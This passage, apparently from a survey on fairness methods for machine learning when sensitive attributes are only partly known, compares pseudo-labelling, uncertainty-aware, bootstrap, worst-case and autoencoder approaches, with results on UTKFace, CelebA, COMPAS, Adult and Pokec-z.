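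Random labels are an imperfect substitute for masking because they dilute the measured gap between groups, and this dilution can be large. Suppose a model accepts 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large one. If 10% of each group have true labels and everyone else gets a random one, the acceptance rate among the randomly labelled is 50% in both groups. The measured rates are then 51% and 49%, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 2. Multiplying the penalty's weight by ten would restore its strength but also amplify the sampling noise. The effect should usually be much milder in CGL, because only the uncertain examples get random labels.

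### Results on faces and criminal records

Jung and colleagues combined CGL with three fairness methods. MFD trains a network to imitate the features of a plainly trained one and uses an MMD penalty to bring the groups' features together. FairHSIC adds an HSIC penalty, and LBC changes the weights of training examples. For each task class, they calculated the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people the model classified correctly. This extends the equal opportunity gap to several classes, and the "worst gap" is its largest value over all classes. They tuned the fairness weight in every setting and reported the model with the smallest worst gap among those at least 95% as accurate as the plainly trained model, or 90% on COMPAS.

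The table shows their results on UTKFace with a 10% label ratio, averaged over four runs. Accuracy is in per cent and gaps are in percentage points. The last row shows the results with full supervision.

| Images without an ethnicity label | Accuracy, MFD | Worst gap, MFD | Worst gap, FairHSIC | Worst gap, LBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 73.88 | 36.00 | 42.00 | 42.50 |
| Random labels | 82.04 | 37.25 | 36.50 | 40.75 |
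| Pseudo-labels | 79.17 | 35.75 | 33.50 | 36.50 |
| CGL | 82.15 | 27.25 | 32.50 | 34.00 |
| None: all labels known | 81.15 | 24.00 | 30.50 | 33.50 |

Training on the labelled images alone can be worse than ignoring fairness. Plain training on all the images had a worst gap of 39 points and an accuracy of 80%. When FairHSIC and LBC discarded the unlabelled images, their worst gaps were larger and their accuracy fell to about 70%. Their gaps varied by several points between runs, so the loss of fairness is less certain than the loss of accuracy.

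CGL with MFD was more than 8 points more accurate than discarding the examples without attribute labels, and it cut the worst gap by 8.75 points. As the label ratio fell from 100% to 10%, its gap grew by 3.25 points, compared with 11.75 points for ordinary pseudo-labels. With FairHSIC and LBC, however, CGL was only 1 to 2.5 points better than ordinary pseudo-labels, which is within the variation between runs.

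CGL outperformed ordinary pseudo-labels even though its own labels were less accurate. At the 10% ratio, 75% of CGL's labels were correct, compared with 78% of the pseudo-labels. In Jung and colleagues' published code, CGL's attribute classifier also trains on less data, because a fifth of its labels are held out for validation. The result seems to depend on which examples have wrong labels. A classifier tends to put similar faces into the same wrong group, so the fairness term compares the wrong people in a consistent way.

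To test this, Jung and colleagues simulated a classifier that was as accurate as theirs but made its errors at random. MFD became much fairer with the simulated labels than with ordinary pseudo-labels, and CGL came close to that result. They also tried UPS, a form of self-training that discards examples with uncertain predictions. Its accuracy fell at low label ratios because discarding those examples also removed their task labels.

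On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the groups were men and women, predicted labels worked well even when only 1% of the images had group labels. MFD with CGL reached 90.14% accuracy and a worst gap of 10.83 points, compared with 82.50% and 15.56 points using the labelled images alone. Ordinary pseudo-labels did almost as well as CGL (90.62% and 11.39 points), as one would expect if the threshold rule has little effect when there are two groups.

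These figures are averages of only two runs, and some are hard to explain except as noise. For example, with FairHSIC at the 1% ratio, the worst gap was about 13 points with either kind of predicted label but 20.56 with all the true labels. At ratios of 5% and 10%, training without the unlabelled images gave MFD its smallest gaps but lowered its accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

COMPAS was harder. It has only about 5,000 records, and they probably reveal ethnicity less clearly than photographs do. The table shows MFD at a 10% ratio:

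| Records without an ethnicity label | Accuracy | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 59.95 | 7.15 |
| Random labels | 64.87 | 18.39 |
| Pseudo-labels | 64.32 | 15.55 |
| CGL | 63.61 | 13.57 |
| None: all labels known | 62.30 | 7.18 |

CGL recovered less than half of the difference between random labels and full supervision. Discarding the examples without attribute labels gave a small gap, but accuracy was below 60% on a binary task. Because CGL was also slightly less accurate than ordinary pseudo-labelling here, Jung and colleagues compared the two across many penalty weights, and CGL had the better trade-off.

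Adversarial debiasing gave inconsistent results on the same data. Its worst gap was larger with CGL than with ordinary pseudo-labels at a 25% ratio (17.96 versus 13.97), but smaller at 10% (13.23 versus 19.57). Jung and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is particularly sensitive to wrong attribute labels.

Researchers can also use pseudo-labels to add data from other datasets. Jung and colleagues trained an attribute classifier on all 20,813 UTKFace training images and used CGL to label 73,377 images from FairFace, keeping their age labels but hiding their ethnicity labels.

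| Training | Data | Accuracy | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | UTKFace | 80.29 | 39.0 |
| MFD | UTKFace | 83.46 | 25.0 |
| Plain | UTKFace and FairFace | 81.15 | 24.0 |
| MFD with CGL | UTKFace and FairFace | 84.38 | 19.5 |

Adding the extra images lowered MFD's worst gap from 25.0 to 19.5 points. Much of the benefit probably comes from the images themselves, because FairFace is ethnically balanced. Plain training on both datasets was already about as fair as MFD on UTKFace alone. With both datasets, the fairness method and its predicted labels account for the last 4.5 points of the reduction. The result also depends on the attribute classifier working on a new collection of photographs, and Jung and colleagues warn that CGL can perform worse when the labelled and unlabelled data differ.

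### Predicting attributes from a social network

Friends often share a region, an age group or an ethnicity, so a person's contacts can reveal an attribute that their own profile does not. *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020) uses this pattern in FairGNN, a method for graph neural networks. Each layer of these networks updates a person's representation with information from their contacts.

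The same similarity between friends makes graph networks less fair. Dai and Wang's Pokec-z dataset covers 67,797 users of a Slovak social network. The task is to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute is their region. More than 95% of the links connect users from the same region. The demographic parity gap was 3.8 points for a network that did not use the links and 9.9 points for a standard graph network.

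FairGNN trains three models together. The estimator, a graph network, predicts the missing attributes. A second graph network predicts the task label, and a discriminator is trained to recover the known or estimated attribute from that network's representations. Adversarial training is unstable on its own, so Dai and Wang add the absolute covariance between the attribute and the prediction to the loss, and train the discriminator with the estimator's probabilities instead of hard labels.

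They prove that this can produce exact demographic parity even when the estimates are wrong. At the optimum of the adversarial game, representations have the same distribution in both estimated groups. Suppose 80% of the people in estimated group 1 truly belong to group 1, as do 30% of those in estimated group 0. If p₁ and p₀ are the distributions of representations in the true groups, then

0.8 p₁ + 0.2 p₀ = 0.3 p₁ + 0.7 p₀

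which simplifies to p₁ = p₀. The percentages don't matter as long as they differ between the two estimated groups, so any estimator that is better than chance will do.

The proof also assumes that, among people with the same true attribute, the estimate is independent of the representation. Otherwise the p₁ on the left and the p₁ on the right are different distributions. Dai and Wang argue that the assumption generally holds because the estimator and the task network share no parameters. But both networks take the same profiles and links as input. A user whose friends mostly live in the other region is likely to get both a wrong estimate and an unusual representation, which breaks the assumption.

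In the experiments, FairGNN came close to demographic parity with very few labels. On Pokec-z, the region was known for 200 users, or 0.3% of the total. A version with a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each contact, had a demographic parity gap of 0.5 points and an accuracy of 70.1%. Without the fairness terms, the same type of network had a gap of 9.1 points and an accuracy of 70.4%. Increasing the number of users with a known region from 200 to 3,000 made little difference to the gap.

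When the estimator was removed, the discriminator had only the 200 known attributes, and the gap grew much larger. Using a weaker estimator that ignored the links widened the gap only slightly, although the estimator's AUC was 0.69 instead of 0.80. AUC is the chance that the estimator ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The small increase in the gap fits the theorem's claim that the estimator needn't be very accurate.

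Dai and Wang also tested FairGNN on 403 basketball players, 50 of them with a known nationality, and the gap fell from 10.2 to 0.7 points. This is weaker evidence because the test set has about 200 players and only around 50 of them come from overseas, so one changed prediction in that group moves the gap by about 2 points.

In all these experiments, the users with a known attribute were a random sample. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, object that members of advantaged groups may disclose their attributes more readily, while others may withhold them for fear of discrimination. Known attributes may also cluster in one part of the network. Their method, FairGLite, trains a graph encoder on the known attributes, freezes it and uses it to produce pseudo-labels. It then learns a mask that filters attribute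 information out of each person's representation, with an MMD penalty between the predicted groups.

FairGLite's fairness term gives more weight to people whose predicted attribute is more certain. Wang and colleagues present this weighting as a way to handle uneven disclosure. It limits the effect of poor predictions, but if few members of a disadvantaged group disclose their attribute, the encoder's predictions may be least certain for that group. The fairness term would then give the least weight to the people it should protect.

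### Finding enough examples of the rarest group

Some methods use pseudo-labels to raise worst-group accuracy instead of closing a gap in predictions. A group here is a combination of task label and attribute, such as blond men. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) first predicts the missing attributes by self-training, then applies Group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

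Predicting the missing labels is difficult because the most important group has the fewest known labels. In one of Nam and colleagues' CelebA experiments, 993 images had a gender label, and only 8 of them showed blond men. With the same confidence threshold for everyone, images from the large groups pass the threshold more easily and dominate the later rounds. Blond men then made up 0.68% of the confident images, although their true share was 0.83%.

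Their method fixes the threshold for the smallest group only. For every other group, it sets the threshold so that roughly the same number of images pass:

| Images used to train the attribute classifier | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for all groups | 45,897 | 43,201 | 15,344 | 712 |
| Separate thresholds | 501 | 528 | 681 | 716 |

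The separate thresholds raised the classifier's accuracy for blond men from 68% to 76%, but lowered it for non-blond women from 92% to 83%. Since there are about fifty times as many non-blond women, far more labels were wrong overall. As with CGL, labels with more errors can be more useful. Nam and colleagues also split the data, training on one part and labeling the other, so that a classifier never labels images it used for self-training. This requires repeating the procedure several times. The final step uses every predicted label, however uncertain.

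The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of artificial images in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The attribute in Waterbirds is the background. "Validation set" means the attribute was known only for the dataset's standard validation images.

| Method | Attribute labels | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Validation set, for tuning only | 47.2 | 72.6 |
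| Spread Spurious Attribute | 5% of the validation set | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Validation set | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 88.5 | 89.2 |

On Waterbirds, 10% of the validation set was enough to reach 88.9%. With that 10%, the attribute classifier trained on only 58 labelled images, including 6 from the rarest group.

A representation can reveal A completely and still give high worst-group accuracy, because Group DRO only requires the model to classify every group well. Nam and colleagues also combined their predicted labels with a contrastive loss that acts on the representation. It pulls together examples that share a task label but differ in the attribute, and pushes apart examples that share the attribute but differ in the task label. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.6% with predicted attributes and 87.4% with true ones. This loss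 brings the groups closer within each task class, as equalized odds requires, but a probe would be needed to measure how much of A remains.

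## Carrying uncertainty about the attribute into training

An attribute classifier outputs a probability, which pseudo-labelling rounds to a group label. Someone with a 55% chance of belonging to group 1 is then treated as a certain member, and the fairness term compares predicted groups that may differ from the real ones. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024) object in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* that rounding "may over-commit to a group just by chance", particularly when the classifier has learned from few labels. CGL replaces the least certain predictions with random labels. Other methods keep the uncertainty and use it in training.

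### Soft labels

The simplest of these methods is a soft label, which counts each example partly in both groups. If pᵢ is the estimated probability that example i belongs to group 1, the MMD penalty becomes

MMD² = ‖ Σ pᵢ φ(zᵢ) / Σ pᵢ − Σ (1 − pᵢ) φ(zᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ) ‖²

With accurate probabilities and enough examples, these weighted averages match the true group averages, because the encoder's only input is the features x, and among people with the same x, a share p belongs to group 1. Applying the same weighting to a classifier's decisions gives an estimate of the demographic parity gap.

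If the two groups are equally large, examples with p near 0.5 have little influence on this estimate.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, p must also depend on Y. Suppose that, among people with identical recorded features, men are more likely than women to earn over $50,000. Earning over $50,000 then makes a person more likely to be a man, but a classifier that uses only x does not use this information.

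Soft labels are also overconfident when the classifier is. If the classifier outputs 0.99 for predictions that are right only 80% of the time, the soft labels are almost the same as hard labels.

Training the attribute classifier and the task model together creates another problem. The fairness penalty can fall because the predicted attributes change, even if the decisions stay the same. In the extreme case, the classifier predicts p = 0.5 for everyone, which makes the estimated gap zero. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by blocking the penalty's gradient from reaching the attribute classifier. In most of their experiments, results were worse without this block.

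Recent work still uses soft labels. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) estimates group probabilities with a mixture model when no attributes are available, then removes from each predictor the part that these probabilities explain. The paper warns that this protects the estimated groups and may protect the true groups less. It leaves constraints that account for errors in the probabilities to future work.

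### FairDSR

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, put more effort into measuring the uncertainty. Their method, FairDSR, first trains an attribute classifier that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, then uses these estimates to decide where to apply fairness constraints.

The attribute classifier consists of two networks with the same architecture. The student learns to predict A by ordinary gradient descent. The teacher has no training loss of its own. Its weights follow the student's slowly:

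new teacher weights = 0.99 · old teacher weights + 0.01 · student weights

The teacher is therefore roughly an average of the last 100 versions of the student, which smooths out the effects of data order and other randomness in training.

To estimate uncertainty, the teacher processes each example several times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units on each pass. The passes give somewhat different probabilities, and their average is p. The uncertainty is the entropy of that average:

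u = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The uncertainty u is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.69 when p = 0.5. For example, three passes that output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 average to p = 0.7, which gives u = 0.61. Three passes that all output 0.7 give the same u, so u does not distinguish a person with ambiguous features from one on whom the passes disagree.

The student minimises

(cross-entropy on attribute-labelled examples) + λ · (consistency loss)

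The consistency loss is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, summed over examples with u below a threshold R and divided by the size of the whole dataset. It needs no attribute labels, so it can use every example. Both λ and R increase gradually at the start to keep training stable.

On Adult, the consistency loss lowered the mean uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 0.19 to 0.15 and improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The drop in uncertainty alone would be weak evidence of better predictions, because a network trained to match its own average can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

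The second phase uses a separate threshold, H, to determine which predictions count as certain. Kenfack and colleagues tuned it on 10% of the training data. The best values were 0.30 for Adult, 0.45 for CelebA, 0.60 for COMPAS and 0.66 for LSAC. LSAC is a dataset of law students in which the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam and the sensitive attribute is gender. These thresholds correspond to probabilities of about 0.91, 0.83, 0.71 and 0.63, so on LSAC a prediction only moderately better than chance counts as certain.

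FairDSR has three variants. The "certain" variant trains the task model under a fairness constraint on examples whose uncertainty u is at most the threshold H, and drops the rest, including their task labels. The "weighted" variant keeps every example but gives the more certain ones more weight in the constraint, much as soft labels do. The "uncertain" variant trains only on examples with u > H, without a fairness constraint.

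The table shows accuracy in per cent and demographic parity gaps in percentage points, averaged over seven runs with logistic regression and a 20% label ratio.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap | CelebA: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.1 | 17.1 | 68.1 | 28.5 | 80.3 | 17.6 |
| Pseudo-labels | 82.9 | 0.9 | 63.4 | 4.9 | 80.0 | 0.8 |
| CGL | 83.4 | 0.9 | 61.2 | 3.2 | 78.2 | 0.8 |
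| FairDSR, certain | 83.0 | 0.7 | 67.6 | 8.5 | 79.3 | 0.3 |
| FairDSR, weighted | 84.6 | 3.2 | 67.2 | 2.7 | 79.9 | 3.8 |
| FairDSR, uncertain | 82.5 | 10.6 | 67.1 | 27.2 | 78.2 | 7.1 |

The benefit is clearest on COMPAS. The weighted variant lost less than 1 point of accuracy relative to plain training, compared with almost 5 points for ordinary pseudo-labels, and its gap was also smaller. On Adult and CelebA, pseudo-labels had already reduced the gap to below 1 point, which left little room to improve fairness. The certain variant was about as accurate as pseudo-labels on Adult and slightly less accurate on CelebA. Kenfack and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraint in experiments with random forests, where the certain variant had better trade-offs than pseudo-labels.

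A strict threshold worked well on Adult but reduced accuracy on COMPAS and on New Adult, a much larger census dataset from 2018, because it removed most of the examples. It can also remove more people from under-represented groups, whose attributes are sometimes harder to predict. Kenfack and colleagues found that these groups were still represented at low thresholds, but they advise checking this.

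Selecting examples by a single network's confidence lowered accuracy substantially, which Kenfack and colleagues attribute to unreliable probabilities. Measuring uncertainty with conformal prediction worked better. This method uses held-out labelled examples to assign each person a set of possible groups that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The prediction counts as certain if the set has exactly one group.

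### Can a model discriminate by an attribute it cannot detect?

FairDSR is based on the hypothesis that a model can hardly discriminate against people whose sensitive attribute is hard to predict. This is exactly true in any part of the data where everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to each group given their features, because the features then have the same distribution in both groups. A decision rule that uses only these features therefore cannot produce a demographic parity gap in that part of the data.

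Kenfack and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing datasets. They trained a logistic regression without fairness constraints on each:

| Dataset | Mean uncertainty | Accuracy in predicting A | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.15 | 85% | 18 |
| CelebA | 0.21 | 83% | 17 |
| COMPAS | 0.39 | 72% | 28 |
| New Adult | 0.42 | 68% | 6 |
| LSAC | 0.66 | 55% | 1.4 |

They conclude that gaps are larger where uncertainty is lower. COMPAS does not fit this pattern, because it has the largest gap even though its uncertainty is close to that of New Adult, whose gap is about a fifth as large. The rank correlation between uncertainty and gap over the five datasets is −0.7, and about 12% of random orderings would give a negative correlation at least this strong.

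The results better fit the weaker claim that uncertainty limits how large the gap can be. When the groups are equally large, the total variation bound implies that no gap can exceed 2b − 1, where b is the accuracy of the best possible attribute classifier. If the classifiers in the table were the best possible, the limits would be 44 points for COMPAS, 36 for New Adult and 10 for LSAC. All three observed gaps are below these limits. How close a model comes to its limit depends on the task.

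The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to uncertainty. The sensitive attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in the others, and the difference between the groups' base rates varies across datasets. LSAC may have a small gap because men and women pass the bar exam at similar rates. Five datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

Uncertainty caused by a shortage of labels offers no protection. An attribute classifier trained on a few hundred people may miss a pattern that distinguishes the groups, even if a task model trained on 100,000 people learns to use it.

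Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems. Kenfack and colleagues trained random forests on different parts of Adult without any fairness constraint, using 95% conformal sets to separate certain from uncertain examples. Training on all examples gave 82% accuracy and a gap of 8 points. The gap rose to 12.3 points when they used only the certain examples and fell to 0.9 points when they used only the uncertain ones.

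This support is weaker than it looks because accuracy with the uncertain examples was only 77%. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone would be almost as accurate and would have no gap. Selecting uncertain examples may also have changed the share of high earners in the training data. A stronger test would compare the uncertain examples with a training set of the same size and the same share of high earners, chosen without regard to uncertainty. On COMPAS, training on uncertain examples reduced the gap by only about 1 point, as the earlier table shows.

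### Minimising the expected gap

Another approach considers every way of filling in the missing attributes and weights each by its probability. The model then minimises

(task loss) + λ · E[ gap(f, A) ]

where f is the model, A is one complete assignment of people to groups, and E is the average over assignments. There are far too many assignments to list, so Jiang and colleagues draw them at random. In each draw, someone with p = 0.7 goes into group 1 with a probability of 70%. The penalty is the average gap over the draws. Their theorem would require about 18,000 draws to guarantee an error below 1 point with 95% probability, but 100 were enough in their experiments.

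An expected gap averages the absolute gaps across possible attribute assignments, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out as they can in a soft-label gap. If the errors in the predicted attributes are independent, this difference matters mainly in small batches, because in a large dataset nearly all the assignments give about the same gap. In a small batch, the expected gap can be well above zero even if the model is fair, so it has the same kind of upward bias as a squared gap.

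Doubt about the attribute classifier itself does not average out in this way, since a faulty classifier can be wrong about thousands of people in the same direction. Dimitrakakis had argued in *Bayesian Fairness* (2017) that definitions of fairness should account for uncertainty about a model's parameters. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fair Regularization Under Datasets With Incomplete Sensitive Information*, apply this idea to missing attributes with an ensemble of neural networks. If the predictions of network k imply a gap of Gₖ, the expected gap over K networks is

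(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K) / K

Suppose the model favours group 1 by 10 points according to half of the networks, and group 0 by 10 points according to the other half. Averaging the networks' probabilities before computing the gap could give a gap near zero, even though the expected absolute gap is 10 points.

Their second method replaces the average with the value-at-risk, a high quantile of the possible gaps. If ten networks imply gaps of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 12 points, the average is 5 but the 90% value-at-risk is 9. This version is more cautious, so it would probably reduce accuracy more than averaging does.

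So far, carrying uncertainty into training has caused little measured loss in performance. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis report that accounting for both kinds of uncertainty improved overall performance as well as fairness. Jiang and colleagues tested their version on Adult and CelebA, hiding 10 to 80% of the attributes, depending on the group, and some task labels. At similar accuracy, it had smaller fairness gaps than three other methods, including MFD with predicted labels. Those results also depend on the generative model that supplies the probabilities, so the improvement may not come entirely from using the expected gap.

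### Adding a safety margin with the bootstrap

Uncertainty remains even if a method uses only the recorded attributes. Suppose 67 men and 33 women have a recorded attribute, and the model accepts 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The standard error of the estimated gap in acceptance rates is about 9 percentage points. A model that keeps the gap below 2 points for these 100 people could easily exceed that limit for everyone else.

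Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, add a safety margin by resampling the attribute-labelled examples. Their method, Bootstrap-S, draws S random samples from them with replacement and solves

minimise the task loss over all examples
subject to Φ(D) ≤ ε and Φ(D₁) ≤ ε, …, Φ(D_S) ≤ ε

Here D is the attribute-labelled set, D₁ to D_S are the resamples, Φ measures the dependence between predictions and A, and ε is the chosen limit. Each constraint has its own weight in the loss, and training adjusts that weight according to how far the model is from meeting the constraint. The estimated dependence varies between resamples, so a model that meets the limit in all of them usually has an average dependence somewhat below ε.

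On Adult, Shah and colleagues kept the sex of only 100 people and used five resamples. When they applied the constraint only to the original 100, the gap on test data stayed above a certain level however low they set ε. Adding constraints on the resamples lowered the gap further, and in most of their experiments the method's gap was close to that of a model trained with all attributes.

They describe the remaining predictive performance as relatively high, but how much is lost depends on the data. In simulations with normally distributed data, a related method with a strict guarantee had lower prediction error as more labels became available, because it then needed a smaller margin. Shah and colleagues also constructed a case in which the margin reduced accuracy by almost nothing once about 350 labels were available. They call this "free fairness" and prove that it can occur, but in other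 cases any missing label makes the best safe predictor less accurate.

The guarantee covers only normally distributed data and demographic parity. Resampling also reuses the same people, so a large network can still overfit the constraints to them.

### Preparing for the worst assignment

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, protect against the least favourable way of filling in the missing attributes. Their method, Worst-off DRO, extends Group DRO to data with missing attributes. The model's weights w solve

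min over w · max over q · max over ĝ in C of Σⱼ qⱼ · ( Σᵢ ĝᵢⱼ ℓᵢ / Σᵢ ĝᵢⱼ )

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, ĝᵢⱼ is the share of example i assigned to group j, and qⱼ is the weight of group j. The weights q add up to 1, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss.

The set C contains the assignments that keep known attributes fixed and give each group a share of the data within a tolerance of its share among the labelled examples. Without the limit on group shares, the worst case could be a tiny group containing only the hardest examples. If attributes are missing completely at random and the tolerance is wide enough, C very probably contains the true assignment. When it does, the minimised loss is an upper bound on the worst group's true loss.

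Lokhande and colleagues tested the method with about 10% of the attributes known. The table shows accuracy in the minority group, followed by average accuracy. They used a version of Adult in which the correlations between group and income were artificially strengthened.

| Method | Waterbirds | Adult | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 60 / 87 | 68 / 92 | 45 / 95 |
| Group DRO, labelled examples only | 44 / 81 | 67 / 90 | 40 / 95 |
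| Worst-off DRO | 65 / 89 | 71 / 91 | 49 / 95 |
| Group DRO, all attributes known | 83 / 92 | 82 / 88 | 80 / 94 |

Average accuracy barely fell, but minority accuracy improved by only 3 to 5 points over plain training and stayed far below its level under full supervision. On CelebA, the improvement was not much larger than the variation between runs.

Spread Spurious Attribute, which predicts the missing labels, reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with about an eighth as many labels. The experiments are not directly comparable, because Lokhande and colleagues first selected models by average accuracy, and their fully supervised model also did worse than the one in Spread Spurious Attribute. Still, a large difference is plausible, because the set C does not use the features and so allows assignments that count an obviously male face as female. Lokhande and colleagues accept this to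 avoid inferring anyone's sensitive attribute, but it means training the model for many assignments that the photographs make very unlikely.

### Four applicants

A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Suppose four loan applicants would all repay, so any difference in acceptance rates between groups contributes to the equal opportunity gap. The bank has recorded which group two of them belong to, and an attribute classifier estimates the group of the other two.

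| Applicant | Recorded group | Probability of group 1 | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | – | 30% |
| 3 | None | 0.6 | 80% |
| 4 | None | 0.4 | 50% |

There are four ways to fill in the missing groups. If the two predictions are independent, their probabilities and gaps are:

| Applicant 3 | Applicant 4 | Probability | Average in group 0 | Average in group 1 | Gap |
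|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.36 | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.24 | 60% | 53.3% | 6.7 |
| Group 0 | Group 1 | 0.16 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.24 | 63.3% | 30% | 33.3 |

Hard labels select the first row, so the gap appears to be zero and the fairness term has no effect. Yet there is a 40% chance that the true gap is at least 30 points. Soft labels give weighted averages of 61% and 49%, a gap of 12 points. The expected gap is 0.24 × 6.7 + 0.16 × 30 + 0.24 × 33.3 = 14.4 points.

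The worst-case gap is 33.3 points, or 30 if each group must have two members. Worst-off DRO would use the loss instead of the gap. If the loss is the chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, it is 45% in both groups with hard labels. It is 60% in group 1 under the worst assignment with two members per group. FairDSR's certain variant would drop applicants 3 and 4 at any of its tuned thresholds, because their uncertainty is 0.67.

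Raising applicant 2's chance of acceptance from 30% to 54% would eliminate the soft-label gap, but the expected gap would be zero only if all four applicants had the same chance. This would hold even if their features indicated very different risks in a larger dataset. In practice, the penalty's weight λ determines how far training moves the applicants toward equal chances.

Averaging over the possibilities can work well for measuring a gap. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines datasets that share some variables but are each missing others, and considers every joint distribution consistent with the data. The average gap over these distributions was close to the true one.

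## Learning from unlabelled examples inside the representation model

Masking leaves examples without attribute labels out of the fairness term, and most alternatives guess the attribute before using these examples there. Another approach trains the encoder on them with an objective that does not need the attribute. The encoder learns either to reconstruct its input or to give similar representations to two versions of the same input. The few attribute labels determine which information it should leave out.

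Supporters of this approach consider pseudo-labels a bad basis for a fairness penalty. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Contrastive Learning with Partially Annotated Sensitive Attributes*, warn that wrong pseudo-labels can make a model less fair. For instance, if an attribute classifier mistakes most short-haired women for men, a penalty that equalises the predicted groups may leave the real groups unequal. A reconstruction loss avoids this problem because its target is the input. However, the main methods of this kind still predict the attribute at some stage, so it matters how much damage wrong predictions can do there.

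### Semi-supervised variational autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input x into a short code h and then rebuilds x from h. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each entry of h, and training samples h from these distributions. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that keeps the distribution of h close to a standard normal. This penalty discourages encoding details that the decoder does not need.

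Kingma, Rezende and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, extended this design to data with few labels. Their decoder receives a label, *a*, along with the code. For handwritten digits, the label specifies which digit to draw and the code describes the handwriting. If the label is a person's sex, the code describes everything else, and storing sex in the code would add little because the decoder already receives it.

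For an example with a recorded label, the cost is

L(x, a) = (reconstruction error given h and a) + (KL penalty on h) − log p(a)

where p(a) is the expected share of group a. For an example without one, a classifier q estimates the probability of each group, and the cost is

U(x) = Σₐ q(a | x) · L(x, a) − H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is highest when it considers both groups equally likely.

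Suppose that the reconstruction loss for a census record is 10 if the decoder receives "woman" and 12 if it receives "man". The classifier can lower the first term of U by moving probability towards "woman", so the record helps to train the classifier even though its true label is unknown. The entropy term keeps that probability from reaching 1, and U is lowest when it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%.

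Self-training accepts a guessed label if the classifier is confident, whereas the autoencoder scores each possible label by how well it explains the input. But the labelled examples still have to establish what the label means. If there are very few, the decoder could start using the label for another distinction that helps reconstruction more, such as married versus single.

The classifier q appears only in the loss for unlabelled examples, so it would not learn directly from the labelled ones. Kingma and colleagues therefore add an ordinary classification loss on the labelled examples, weighted in proportion to the size of the whole training set.

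### Treating the sensitive attribute as the missing label

In *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, Botros and Tomczak (2018) tested a method for learning fair representations when few examples have a sensitive attribute, using Adult with sex recorded for 5% of the examples. They used the autoencoder's code as the representation and also trained it to predict income. Their work predates Semi-FairVAE, which Wu and colleagues present as the first such method to their knowledge.

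The code still contained information about sex even when the decoder was given the attribute. Without a fairness penalty, a standard fair autoencoder reached 84.8% accuracy, but the average predicted probability of a high income differed by 11.4 percentage points between men and women. Sex correlates with income, so training the code to predict income tends to keep some information about sex in it.

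Botros and Tomczak then compared two penalties. An MMD penalty, which needs observed attributes, reduced the difference to 6.1 points at best. A penalty based on mutual information reduced it to 4.9 points, with 82.3% accuracy. The second penalty compares the codes the encoder produces for the same person when the attribute input is set to "man" and when it is set to "woman". It weights the two by the classifier's probabilities, so it can use every example.

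When all attributes were recorded, the smallest difference was 2.5 points at a similar accuracy. The comparison is not exact because the income loss had a weight of 20 in the runs with few labels and 1 in the others.

The mutual information penalty also doesn't ensure that the codes hide sex. An encoder that ignores its attribute input produces the same code for "man" and "woman" and incurs no penalty, even if the person's other features reveal their sex. The smaller difference on Adult is therefore an empirical result, not one the formula guarantees. A logistic regression probe predicted sex from the codes with 67.4% accuracy, barely above the 67.0% from always guessing "man", but linear probes can miss a great deal of the information in the codes.

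An autoencoder can also model why attributes are missing. Jiang and colleagues, whose expected-gap penalty uses probabilities from such a model, treat "not stated" as a possible answer and learn how often each group gives it. Suppose two groups are equally large, and 60% of women but only 20% of men withhold their sex. Women then make up 75% of those who withhold it and a third of those who state it. A classifier that learns the groups' shares from people who answered will therefore underestimate the share of women among those who did not. Jiang and colleagues put a prior on the withholding rates so that the model cannot swap the meanings of the two groups.

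A model can lower its fairness penalty simply by changing its predictions of people's sensitive attributes. Jiang and colleagues prevent this by blocking a gradient, and a newer autoencoder, FDVAE, is also designed to prevent it. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, FDVAE uses the limited attribute labels to separate demographic information from the rest of the representation.

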